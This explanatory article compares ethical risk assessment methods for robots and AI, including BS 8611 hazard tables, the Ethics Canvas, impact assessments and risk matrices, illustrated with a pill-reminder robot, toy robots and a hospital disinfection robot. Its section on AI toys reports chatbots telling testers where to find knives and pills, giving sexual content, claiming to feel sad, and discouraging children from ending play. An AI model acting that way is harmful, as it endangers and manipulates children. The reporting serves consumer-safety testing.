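# Ethical risk assessment of AI and robotic systems: impact assessments, ethics canvases and safety cases compared

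## What ethical risk assessment is and where its methods come from

Ethical risk assessment is the practice of working out what harm a technical system could do beyond physical injury, to whom, how likely and serious that harm would be, and what to do about it. Developers and public agencies mostly carry it out before a system goes into use, and sometimes again afterwards. A similar practice has existed for longer in research. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, a worked example about an imaginary smart teddy bear, remark that research ethics committees already do essentially the same thing. Its application to robots and artificial intelligence is newer, and the several methods in use have quite different origins. Depending on the method, the result is a completed worksheet, a table of rated risks, a score, or a written argument that the system is acceptable.

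### A robot that reminds someone to take a pill

Picture a robot in the home of an older person who lives alone. At set times it rolls over and reminds the resident to take a pill. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, used almost exactly this function to try out one assessment method, and a simpler relative is already on sale. ElliQ, a talking companion robot that sits on a table and looks like a desk lamp, keeps track of its user's medications. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, report that Washington State began to reimburse it in 2026 through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. (Two of the seven work for the company that makes it.)

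A physical safety check would naturally start with ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots from the international standards body ISO (2014). Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) write in *Robot Accident Investigation* that its hazards include battery charging, the robot's motion, wrong autonomous decisions, and people failing to notice the robot. They call these safety hazards "but not ethical" ones. An engineer using the list would ask whether the resident could trip over the robot at night, or whether the charger could start a fire. In the final draft of a second edition, ISO still focuses on physical safety, basing its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people touch.

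Suppose the robot passes. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) simulates what can happen next. The robot reminds the resident to take their medicine. The resident snoozes the reminder once, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that they have not taken the medicine. It can report this immediately to an off-site care worker. It can log the missed dose, which the care worker will see at one of several reviews that week, and reset its timer. Or it can remind the resident again, which leaves the choice with them but amounts to mere logging if the robot does it repeatedly. An immediate report protects the resident's health but takes away some of their autonomy, their say over their own life. Logging preserves their autonomy but gives their health less protection. Somebody has to choose a setting, and either choice affects the resident even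 though no part has failed and no one has tripped.

Ramanayake and Nallur score the robot's options numerically, and the scores depend a good deal on judgement. They treat an immediate report as reducing the resident's autonomy as much as disobeying an instruction would. They give logging a positive autonomy score, on the assumption that the resident meant to skip the dose. That assumption is fair for someone who has decided against a pill with nasty side effects, but wrong for someone with early dementia who pressed the button out of habit and never decided to skip the dose.

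Ordinary home life raises more worries. A visitor may be in the room when the reminder sounds, a daughter who pays for the robot may expect to read its logs, and the resident may come to rely on it and lose the habit of keeping track. Berlinger and colleagues report that ElliQ's developers faced versions of all three. The developers debated whether a caregiver who buys the robot has any claim on the data, and decided that the user should control it. Under the company's code of ethics, the robot also limits how often it starts a conversation each day and takes extra care with medical details when other people are present. Berlinger and colleagues read the company's documents but did not watch the robot in anyone's home, so this is evidence only of what the company intends.

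### The basic terms

*Ethical harm* is damage, beyond physical injury, to people's psychological well-being, rights or dignity, or to society or the environment. The resident suffers this harm when the robot announces a prescription in front of a visitor, or when a care worker phones about a dose the resident had the right to refuse. An *ethical hazard* is a property, function or use of a system that could lead to such harm. The robot's loud voice and its rule for reporting missed doses are both ethical hazards. Under BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), a British standard on the ethical design of robots, physical hazards also count as ethical hazards, since safe design is part of ethical design. Keeping physical hazards separate from the others makes it easier to see what a safety check leaves out.

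An *ethical risk* is an ethical hazard together with how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The same hazard can carry very different risks. The reporting rule matters little to a resident who asked for her daughter to be told, but a great deal to one who left a nursing home to get away from supervision. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, likewise reports that monitoring in general lets people stay in their own homes for longer in some settings, while in others people experience it as a serious invasion of privacy.

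A *stakeholder* is any person or group that uses, runs, profits from or is affected by a system. The pill robot's stakeholders include the resident, the daughter, the care worker who reads the logs, the manufacturer, the insurer and visitors. Leineweber and colleagues divide care robots' stakeholders into those who receive care, those who provide it, and society with its healthcare system. Care workers are easy to overlook, but a robot may add to their chores because somebody has to clean it, and their managers may use it to monitor their performance.

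A *mitigation* is a change to the design, rules or use of a system that lowers a risk. The manufacturer could have the robot flash a light instead of speaking when it detects a second voice, or let the resident decide during set-up who hears about missed doses. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after mitigation. The robot may fail to detect a quiet visitor, and a resident who agreed to the reports in January may have forgotten by June. Mitigations can also create new hazards, because a robot has to listen for other people's voices in order to detect them.

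### Four families of method

An *ethics canvas* is a one-page worksheet of labelled boxes that guides a group through stakeholders, impacts and remedies. The format comes from the Business Model Canvas, whose elements Alexander Osterwalder proposed in 2005. Its nine blocks put a firm's customers, finances, infrastructure and offer on a single sheet so that a team can see the trade-offs among them. *Discussing Ethical Impacts in Research and Innovation* adapted the format for ethics, to serve engineers and computer scientists whom existing methods suited badly. According to its handbook, the ADAPT Centre's *The Ethics Canvas*, the canvas also draws on ethical impact assessment and on value sensitive design, an approach that builds human values into a technology from the start. A team designing the pill robot might finish a canvas session with a sheet full of notes about the daughter, the care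 worker and the visitor.

Impact assessments come from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires a written statement before certain government actions that significantly affect the environment. The statement describes good and bad effects, and usually alternatives, for officials and the public to read. According to the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, private firms had to take part early on because the law covered any project that needed federal money or a federal permit, and later versions dealt with privacy, human rights, surveillance and eventually algorithms. An *algorithmic impact assessment* is a documented procedure, often required by law or policy, for judging the effects of an algorithmic system on people. Selbst says its two goals are to have the people who build a system think through its effects while the system is still easy to change, and to have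 them record what they decided and why. In his view, the tool is best suited to cases where the builders know most about the likely effects but have little incentive to look into them, and the public has no other way to find out.

Hazard analysis comes from the engineering of systems whose failure can injure or kill. Assessors identify what could go wrong, judge how likely and how bad it would be, and choose remedies. Winfield and Winkle point to long-established standards of this kind for medical devices and machinery. In HAZOP (hazard and operability), a well-known technique, a team applies prompt words such as "late" or "never" to each function of a design. For example, the team might ask whether a late pill reminder could injure someone. Menon and colleagues adapted the technique so that teams can also ask whether it could cause ethical harm.

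A *safety case*, which developed in the same industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) identifies accidents and complexity as two reasons industries adopted safety cases. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led the UK offshore industry to adopt them formally. Increasingly complicated electronics and supply chains pushed the car industry to do the same. A safety case is one type of *assurance case*, which can argue that a system has any stated property, not only safety. An *ethics assurance case* argues that using the system is ethically acceptable. Anyone writing one for the pill robot would have to defend the missed doses, the logs and the visitors together.

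These families overlap. Porter and colleagues expect impact assessments to serve as evidence in assurance cases, and the canvas already draws on ethical impact assessment, according to its handbook.

### What AI impact assessments have in common

By 2021 there were so many impact assessments for AI that it was hard to say whether they shared a single method. Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tried to collect them all in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*. They searched four academic databases and three web search engines and wrote to 242 organisations active in AI. When they stopped in September 2021, they had 181 documents. They excluded most of these, usually because the documents were about using AI in some other kind of assessment, or discussed AI impact assessments without explaining how to do one. The remaining 38 ranged from short blog posts to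 online surveys and spreadsheets. Sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies, and the rest from companies, civil society, and standards or professional organisations.

The 38 procedures typically centre on a list of questions, which assessors often justify by reference to human rights, existing law or a set of ethical principles. Many involve stakeholders, both experts and the groups that the system affects. Most also include mitigations, which may be technical, such as removing bias from training data, or organisational, such as letting a person intervene. There is broad agreement that assessors should repeat the process as the system changes. The procedures cover human rights more often than any other issue and seldom cover environmental effects. Only one distinguishes between short-term, medium-term and long-term risks.

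They also share weaknesses. Many of the procedures turn answers into scores, and Stahl and colleagues warn that this scoring can be highly subjective. An organisation that assesses its own system has a conflict of interest. Few of the documents mention a penalty for skipping the assessment, and most rely on persuading organisations that it will benefit them. The largest gap is that, as Stahl and colleagues found, it is unclear whether an assessment leads to the promised benefits or how anyone would measure them.

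Assessors can sometimes measure the effects of an AI system itself. Stahl and colleagues cite a study of a parole board that had begun to use machine-learning forecasts. The researchers looked at whether the board released a different share of prisoners or different kinds of prisoner, and at what happened to arrests afterwards. They had a comparison group because the board had phased in the forecasts. Measuring the effects of a pill robot is harder because they include effects on dignity, which are not as easy to count as arrests.

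Some of this account is out of date. By October 2022, Stahl and colleagues had noted newer, more detailed government templates and a Canadian directive that makes an assessment mandatory.

### Four tasks

People expect different things from these methods, so a fair comparison has to separate four tasks: finding hazards, ranking them, justifying a decision to use the system, and making someone answerable for it.

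Finding the pill robot's hazards means noticing that the reporting rule or the daughter's access to the logs could do harm at all. That takes imagination and the right people in the room, and Winfield and Winkle concede that their own method may not expose every ethical risk. Leineweber and colleagues still identified at least 60 broad ethical aspects of care robots, including benefits and open questions, in the 248 publications they reviewed. They declined to weigh these aspects because, they say, no accepted procedure exists for doing so, and they caution that much of the debate rests more on hope and fear than on evidence. A care home manager could therefore use the list to identify concerns, but not to decide which to address first.

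Ranking hazards requires estimates of their likelihood and severity. An engineer can consult failure records to estimate these for a battery fire. Winfield and Winkle point out that there is no agreed measure of excessive trust in a robot, and its severity may differ between cultures. A team can therefore rank hazards badly even when its list is complete. Careful ranking also doesn't reveal hazards missing from the list, and one of those may be the worst.

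Even a correct ranking of the risks does not settle whether to use the robot. That also depends on the benefits, the alternatives (such as a weekly pill box and a phone call), and whether the people who bear the residual risk also benefit. There is little reason to put sensors in the resident's home if she remembers her pills perfectly well, even if every risk is low. Using the robot may be right despite a high privacy risk if missed doses have twice put her in hospital and she wants it. Leineweber and colleagues describe cases in which a benefit may be available only to those who accept a particular hazard, such as constant monitoring in exchange for security. Better measurement will not settle those cases, because somebody has to decide which value matters more.

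Making someone answerable means requiring a particular person or organisation to explain the decision to people who can challenge it, and to put things right if harm follows. A good justification does not ensure this, because the resident may still have nobody to complain to even if the manufacturer has argued its case well. Leineweber and colleagues report a related worry from the literature that the person receiving care could have to pay if a care robot damages property and the law does not hold the designer, vendor or care facility responsible.

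An assessment can also make an organisation answerable without improving its designs. Selbst argues that impact assessments will improve design only in organisations with a sense of social obligation, but that the records are worth having from the others too. A firm that fills in the forms just to satisfy a regulator may find few hazards itself, but still leave records that let somebody else find them later and ask who signed the assessment.

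## Robot toys: listing and rating ethical hazards under BS 8611

An engineer looking for a robot's ethical hazards can start from a ready-made list. The best known is in BS 8611, the British standard that began as BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). Winfield and Winkle think the standard is almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical one in robotics.

BS 8611 provides guidance rather than binding rules. BSI wrote it for designers, managers, operators and systems integrators, among others, to supplement existing safety standards for industrial, medical and personal care robots. According to Winfield and Winkle, the core of the 2016 edition is a set of 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception, addiction, loss of privacy, loss of jobs, and people's tendency to treat robots as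 people. The standard also includes advice on mitigating each risk and checking that the mitigation works. In March 2023 BSI replaced this edition with a new one, revising a table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks. The assessments of RoboTed and Purrble, the two toys discussed next, used the 2016 edition.

An assessor still has to decide which of the 20 general hazards apply to this robot, how each could arise, whom it would affect, and how likely and serious the harm would be. The assessor also has to think of hazards that are not on the list, since Winfield and Winkle warn that it is not exhaustive.

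The standard's definition of ethical risk makes the rating step harder. It defines the risk as the probability of ethical harm, given the frequency and severity of exposure to the hazard, but severe exposure is different from severe harm. A child may use a talking toy every evening without harm, while one leaked recording could hurt her badly.

### RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle based RoboTed on Teddy, the robot bear in Steven Spielberg's 2001 film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, but limited its abilities to something closer to 2020 technology. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, learns her name and responds to hugs and tickles. It sings, and it tells stories that the child can interrupt with questions. Parents can also use it to mind the child remotely by watching, listening and speaking through the bear. It has cameras for eyes, motorised limbs for crawling, and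 a Wi-Fi connection to a cloud service that recognises speech and runs a chatbot.

For each hazard, Winfield and Winkle described how harm could arise, gave a rating of high, medium or low, and proposed a mitigation. They replaced the standard's four groups with their own: physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental. Of the 13 hazards, they rated four high, eight medium and one low. Eight are shown below. Their table has no column for the people at risk, so the second column here is inferred from their descriptions.

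| Hazard | People at risk | Rating | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trips over the crawling bear | Anyone in the home, particularly adults | Medium | Add an audible crawling sound |
| The child plays obsessively | The child and the family she neglects | Medium | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
| The child believes the bear has feelings for her | The child | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
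| The child cannot tell whether her parents are listening | The child | High | Announce child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices |
| Parents rely too much on the child minder | The child | High | Remove the child minder |
| Hackers take over the sensors and controls | The child and her parents | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Thieves steal images and voice recordings | The child and her household | Medium | Delete personal data immediately, in a way that others can audit |
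| Nobody can investigate an accident because there are no records | Anyone the bear harms | High | Build in a secure local data logger |

The fourth row is a good example of what this kind of assessment adds to a safety check, because it covers problems that can arise even when the bear is working properly. The child might confide in the bear, thinking they are alone, while her parents watch. Or she might tell it something she wants her parents to know but is too embarrassed to say to their faces, when nobody is listening.

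The assessment added the sleep function and the data logger to the design, with the logger keeping only the last few hours of data. It also changed the chatbot's language, the batteries and the materials (Winfield and Winkle suggest a wooden skeleton), and removed the child minder function, which they considered too risky. These changes exist only on paper, and nobody has tested whether the sleep function shortens playtime.

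Some of the mitigations also conflict with others or make them unnecessary. A bear that announces it needs to sleep is claiming a bodily need, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against language that suggests feelings. Removing child-minder mode makes it pointless to announce that mode. Winfield and Winkle treat each row separately and do not rate the hazards again after mitigation, so a reader cannot tell how much risk they think remains.

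Winfield and Winkle had to add five hazards that were not in BS 8611's list: weak security, missing accident records, parts that nobody can repair, materials that nobody can recycle, and the "uncanny valley", the fear that people may feel when a robot is almost but not quite lifelike. They rated the first two high. A team that considered only the standard's 20 hazards would have missed half of RoboTed's most serious risks, by Winfield and Winkle's ratings.

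### Purrble, a real toy

An imaginary bear can be given every troublesome feature at once, but it has never been used by a child, so Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*, applied the method to a toy that people could buy. (Other researchers have used a similar table for a hospital disinfection robot.) Purrble, made by the company Sproutel, is a small plush creature that helps children manage their emotions. It vibrates like a racing heart, then slows as the child strokes it, until it purrs. The child is meant to calm down by calming the toy. The mechanism is little more than a counter: a touch on the back adds one point, and turning the toy upside down takes away 20. Purrble has no speech or network connection, and it collects no data.

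The eleven co-authors did the assessment themselves, drawing on experience in AI, ethics, social robotics and psychology, among other fields. Two of them, Petr Slovak and Nikki Theofanopoulou, had already published studies describing Purrble's design, so the team knew the toy well but was not fully independent of it. They asked Sproutel about ordinary toy hazards, such as eyes that fall off and choke a child. Sproutel replied that it had certificates of compliance with product safety requirements, so the team left those hazards out. They report no sessions with children, parents or teachers, although they conclude that design teams "cannot rely on their own judgement" and should engage potential users.

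They listed 12 hazards. Two are physical. The hard battery pack could hurt someone if a child throws the toy, and the fur is not washable, which matters when children share it. Three are the same environmental hazards as RoboTed's. They found no privacy or security hazards, as one would expect from a toy that stores and sends no data.

Several of the seven psychological hazards come from the people around the toy rather than from its features. A child who depends on Purrble, which is meant to relieve anxiety, may become more anxious when the battery dies or a sibling takes it. Classmates may see it as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. Parents may use it as a quick fix and not address the underlying problem. Winfield and colleagues say that such risks are hard to identify from BS 8611 alone, and credit the co-authors' varied backgrounds for finding them. This suggests that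 the choice of assessors matters at least as much as the list of hazards they start from.

These hazards were awkward to rate. The team rated disruption to family relationships as low, medium and high at once, because the risk differs so much between families, and left mitigation for a later study. They judged overreliance to be a low risk for now, partly because Purrble was new to the market. That conflates the number of children affected with the risk to each child. Higher sales would increase the number, but would not obviously change the risk to a child who already has the toy.

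Several mitigations also depend on adults to limit playing time or consider whether another kind of support would be better. Yet Sproutel's toy is designed to be used without training for either children or adults. Winfield and colleagues do not report that the company changed anything as a result of the assessment. They also leave open whether a firm could adopt all their mitigations and still make an adequate return.

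### The AI toys that reached the shops

A toy much like RoboTed was on sale within five years. The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four toys with built-in chatbots for its annual safety report, but one could not keep an internet connection. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the other three: Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio; and Miko 3, a small wheeled robot with a face on a screen. The researchers asked about dangerous objects and adult topics, held conversations of up to an hour, tried to say goodbye, and looked at privacy and parental controls.

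Kumma did worst. With its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it explained where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. With another model that owners could select, it explained step by step how to strike a match. In long conversations, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the researcher had not mentioned.

Winfield and Winkle missed this hazard. Their only row about the chatbot's language concerns feelings, and no row covers dangerous instructions or sexual content, even though they had specified a chatbot and a child who interrupts it with questions. Older toys may partly explain the gap. Murray and colleagues recall Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015 that picked its replies from thousands of prewritten lines. A designer could have read all of those lines, but nobody can read in advance everything a modern chatbot might say. Still, Winfield and colleagues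 published the same 13 rows again in 2022. Asking what happens when the bear answers a question it should refuse would have helped, and HAZOP's prompt words can raise that sort of question.

They did better on three other hazards, the first of which is deception. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if she left, it answered that it "would feel very sad". Winfield and Winkle wanted to keep this sort of sentence out of RoboTed's chatbot.

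The second is obsessive play. SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season* quotes PIRG's finding that none of the toys let parents limit playing time or require breaks. RoboTed's sleep function was meant to do roughly that. Winfield and Winkle had pictured a bear so appealing that the child would not put it down, but not one that would discourage her from stopping. Miko 3 awarded gems for daily use, and it once responded to a request to leave by showing a scared face and suggesting another activity. It also displayed prompts for content that required a paid subscription. Winfield and Winkle might have considered sales pressure if they had kept BS 8611's group of commercial and financial hazards.

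The third hazard is privacy, and here too they saw only part of the problem. They worried about thieves stealing a child's recordings, while PIRG was more concerned about toys that listen as part of their normal operation. One of these toys surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, that recordings may go to the toy maker, probably to the AI company behind the chatbot, and possibly to other companies.

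PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, with mixed results. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects, and that their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after failing PIRG's tests the year before. A robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even with its "Minor Mode" on, which the company claims stops new photos. The Ropet case shows why mitigations need testing. BS 8611 suggests ways to test them, but RoboTed's table has no column for the results.

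Kumma, however, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. OpenAI told reporters that it had suspended Kumma's maker, FoloToy, for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, and Combs (2025) reports that it changed the bear after an internal safety audit. Giella adds that Miko 3 protested less when researchers ended a conversation, and that parents could switch off its chatbot. Companies could fix many of these faults, but it took outside testers and bad publicity to get them to do it.

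These tests show what the toys can say but don't measure how often children hear it. PIRG's adult researchers deliberately probed the toys, and Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Common Sense Media, another advocacy group, found more than a quarter of AI toy responses unsuitable for children. Neither PIRG nor Common Sense Media measured whether the toys harmed children.

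Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged. Amazon then removed more, and it now requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys. Giella reports that California will ban the manufacture and sale of certain AI companion toys for children under 16 for four years from January 2027. New York will impose a similar five-year ban from February 2027 on toys for children aged 12 and under. These bans temporarily take a whole kind of toy off the market, whereas Winfield and Winkle removed one function from their bear because it was too risky.

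### What a rating can carry

RoboTed's ratings are single letters, and it is not entirely clear what they measure. Winfield and Winkle introduce them as the likelihood that the risk occurs, but they remove the child minder because "the risk and its consequences are so great", which also brings in severity. A reader who sees "medium" beside stolen recordings cannot tell whether Winfield and Winkle thought theft was likely but fairly harmless, or unlikely but very harmful.

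The usual way to rank hazards is with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell gives a priority level. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that organisations use these grids for risks ranging from terrorism to highway construction, although little rigorous research has tested whether they improve decisions. He argues that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order.

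*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of his examples. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably happen often enough to get the top frequency rating. An ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak comes out as a medium risk. Ten pounds counts as marginal or even critical, so the second comes out as high. But five ounces an hour is 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the second leak. A team that trusted the matrix would fix the smaller leak first. (This assumes that damage is proportional to the amount of fuel. If only a large spill could reach a river, the matrix might be right after all.)

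A risk matrix does even worse when the likely risks are mild and the severe ones are rare, which is fairly common. Suppose a toy maker scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and calls any score below 0.5 "low". Its matrix rates a risk low if both scores are low, and medium if only one is. An upsetting answer from the chatbot has a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35, so it is a low risk. A leaked recording has a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65, so it is a medium risk. Multiplying the scores gives 0.14 for the upsetting answer and only 0.065 for the leak, the reverse of the matrix's order. If the two scores add up to 0.75 for every risk on the list, as they do here, the matrix is wrong every time it places one risk above another, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, calls such a matrix "worse than useless"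 for this reason.

Unlike the fuel in the fuel example, a child's mistaken belief that a bear loves her can't be measured. Winfield and Winkle's ratings are therefore almost impossible to prove wrong, which is a weakness. Different assessors may also disagree widely. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, cites research in which individuals using risk matrices reached vastly different evaluations. It recommends defining each level unambiguously, preferably in numbers, but RoboTed's three levels have no definitions.

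Defenders of ratings reply that nobody should mistake them for measurements, and that a rough order of priority is enough for a team to start with. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, admits that they can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them. The EFSA guidance also says that they are easy to use and let other people see what the assessors did, though not necessarily why. Some of the mathematical problems are avoidable. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) sets out a way of using a matrix that is consistent with decision theory, provided that the matrix is an adequate model of the risk, which nobody has shown for psychological harm from toys.

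The defence works fairly well for RoboTed. Winfield and Winkle proposed a mitigation for all 13 hazards, including the only one they rated low, so a wrong rating would have made little difference. The defence works less well for a company that can deal with only the top few rows, because Cox's complaint is about priorities. A toy maker that fixed only RoboTed's four high-rated hazards would have left the medium-rated hazards of deception, obsessive play and stolen recordings unaddressed. Those are the rows closest to the faults that PIRG later found in real toys. PIRG's findings don't prove the high ratings wrong, since it was not testing whether hackers could break in or whether the toys kept accident records.

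## A hospital disinfection robot: the Ethics Canvas followed by a risk assessment

A team working from BS 8611 starts with hazards that other people have identified and asks which of them its own robot has, whereas a team using the Ethics Canvas starts by asking how the robot would change the lives of the people around it. Conor McGinn, an engineer at Trinity College Dublin, used the canvas alone for a robot that hosts bingo games. Later, McGinn and five co-authors used the canvas and then BS 8611 for a robot that disinfects hospital rooms.

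### The nine blocks of the canvas

According to *Discussing Ethical Impacts in Research and Innovation*, the canvas's designers wanted a group to be able to finish the sheet within an hour and a half without looking anything up. They drew up nine versions and tried successive ones on more than 260 students. As they revised the canvas, they replaced academic terms with plainer ones, such as "collective" with "group".

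The number of boxes also changed, from twelve in the worksheet for version 1.7, *Ethics Canvas*, to the nine in the table below for version 1.9, from 2018. The shorter version has no boxes for the products on offer, the resources needed to make them, or the interests of outside groups. Reijers, Lewis and colleagues point out in *The Ethics Canvas Handbook*, which goes with the longer version, that an imaging application could end up in a hospital or in an airport body scanner. The effects would be very different, so without a products box, a group has to settle which product it is assessing before it starts.

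The nine blocks fall into three stages: listing who is affected (blocks 1 and 2), discussing the impacts (3 to 8) and choosing remedies (9). *Informing the Design of HRI Systems through Use of the Ethics Canvas* (McGinn, 2020) applies them to human-robot interaction (HRI) with Stevie, a robot that was going to host bingo and similar games in a retirement community on the US east coast. Most of the people who did the analysis were engineers with no formal training in ethics.

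| Block | What the group writes down | Entries for the bingo robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Individuals | Types of people the system affects | Residents and care staff, mostly women; front-line workers, many from minorities |
| 2. Groups | Organisations and communities it affects | Residents' committees, families, insurers |
| 3. Behaviour | Changes in habits and activities | Isolated residents join in more; more missed or late appointments |
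| 4. Relations | Changes in how people deal with each other | Staff spend less time with residents |
| 5. Worldviews | Changes in how people see society | Fewer stereotypes about older people and technology; a sense that even sociable jobs can go to machines |
| 6. Group conflicts | Disputes the system could cause | Activities staff feel replaced; families object to the risk |
| 7. Failure | Harm if the system breaks or people misuse it | Injury, exposed personal data, distress, distrust of robots |
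| 8. Resources | Harm from what the system uses up | Extra work to manage the robot; insurance, training and building costs |
| 9. Remedies | Ways to deal with the most important impacts | Design workshops with stakeholders, information sessions, partial human control, a gradual roll-out |

McGinn writes that the bingo robot did not look ethically complex at first. Nobody could have found most of these entries by inspecting the robot, because they concern the staff, the families and the daily timetable. But McGinn had already run focus groups and interviews at the community and observed life there, so it is hard to know how much the canvas itself contributed. The entries also include benefits, which RoboTed's table of hazards left out.

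Block 9 is the weak point. The group has to pick the most important impacts (four in version 1.7) and suggest what to do about each, but the canvas has no method for choosing them, so the most confident person in the room may decide. Most of McGinn's remedies were about how to introduce the robot, and only partial human control changed the machine itself. Another remedy was a formal review under BS 8611, so McGinn evidently did not think the canvas was enough on its own.

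### What the students thought of it

When the canvas came out, the evidence behind it was a classroom exercise. *Discussing Ethical Impacts in Research and Innovation* describes 109 business and IT students who were designing new digital applications for a course. They heard a one-hour lecture on the canvas, split into groups of three or four, and spent about an hour filling in the online version for their own projects. Afterwards the canvas's designers invited the students to rate a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but only 31 did.

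Those 31 mostly liked the exercise. About 84% agreed or strongly agreed that it had improved their understanding of their project's possible ethical impacts, and 73% that it had widened their view of who might be affected. Fewer (61%) thought the impacts they had discussed fitted the canvas's structure. Just under half expected the exercise to influence the design of their technology, and 57% expected it to influence their business model.

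These figures measure how useful the students thought the canvas was. The designers did not report whether the impacts on the sheets were plausible or important, or whether students with blank paper would have come up with as many. They admit that the students who answered may have been the keenest, and the 84% amounts to at most 26 people out of 109.

The designers infer that most respondents had discussed new impacts, because only 21% disagreed that they had considered impacts that were new or unclear to them. This conclusion is also too strong, because the scale had a neutral midpoint and the other 79% may include students who chose it.

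### A robot that cleans with ultraviolet light

Slow disinfection gave radiology departments a pressing reason to want a cleaning robot in 2020. McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Applicability of Robot-Assisted UV Disinfection in Radiology*, interviewed staff at two Irish hospitals in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Disinfecting a scanning room after an infectious patient took at least half an hour. In the larger hospital it could take an hour and a half, because the contract cleaners were so busy that they often arrived late. A CT scanner previously used for four or five patients an hour could now be used for only one.

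Ultraviolet light inactivates microbes quickly but can hurt skin and eyes, and cleaning staff could not share a room with the other robots the team compared. The team built a prototype called Violet, with a lamp partly enclosed by a metal shield that controls which parts of the room the light reaches, so in principle staff could keep working nearby. In tests at the two hospitals, the light removed all measurable microbes from 22 of 24 surfaces. Letting people stay in the room makes Violet more useful than the other robots, but a fault in the shield or the navigation could expose them to the light.

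*Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot* (McGinn, Scott and colleagues, 2023) later studied the introduction of a robot in the radiology department of a European hospital. The robot was very probably Violet, since CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, lists the paper among the Violet project's publications on its page *Akara Violet Robotic Infection Control System*.

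The team filled in the canvas first. They identified 49 ways the robot was likely to affect key stakeholders and 11 ways failure or misuse was likely to affect the hospital's service. They drew eight mitigations from these. They then carried out a risk assessment under BS 8611, rated nine risks as highly likely, and proposed eight more mitigations.

The earlier paper on Violet, which includes hospital interviews from March 2020, suggests what could go in such a canvas. Patients might get their scans sooner. Radiographers, who had to wipe down the medical equipment, might have less cleaning to do but also have a robot to look after. Contract cleaners might lose work. Under failure, the lamp might miss a surface that is in shadow, a known problem with ultraviolet disinfection. Under misuse, staff might stop wiping surfaces by hand because they trust the robot, although ultraviolet light does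 not remove dirt and works best alongside ordinary cleaning. Training staff in what the robot cannot do and continuing to test surfaces for microbes would be sensible ways to reduce both risks.

A list of general hazards could turn up problems that a group discussion might miss. BS 8611 lists loss of privacy, and the Violet prototype carried a webcam and a depth camera. A group thinking about germs and waiting times might not ask what those cameras capture in a department where patients may be partly undressed, but an assessor working through the list would have to consider privacy. Possible mitigations are to stop the cameras from storing images or to run the robot only between patients.

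### Did the hospital need both tools?

McGinn and colleagues concluded in the 2023 study that the tools are complementary. They found that the canvas encouraged subjective, critical thinking from the bottom up, while the risk assessment gave a broader, more top-down and objective view.

The first half of this is believable, because people who know a department can describe how a late cleaner holds up a scanner, and no general standard would contain that. The claim to objectivity is weaker, because every assessor uses the same list of hazards but still has to judge the likelihoods, as with the ratings of RoboTed and Purrble. Likelihood alone also leaves out severity. An eye injury from the lamp might be very unlikely and still deserve more attention than something that happens every week.

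The risk assessment doubled the total number of mitigations from eight to sixteen, but it is unclear from the counts whether it found any hazards that the canvas had missed. The nine likely risks could all have been on the canvas already, in which case the assessment helped the team choose which known risks to address. That would still be useful, given how little help block 9 offers. The canvas had produced 60 entries and only eight mitigations. Some of the entries may have been benefits that needed no remedy, and one mitigation can cover several problems, but a team with a list that long needs some way to sort it.

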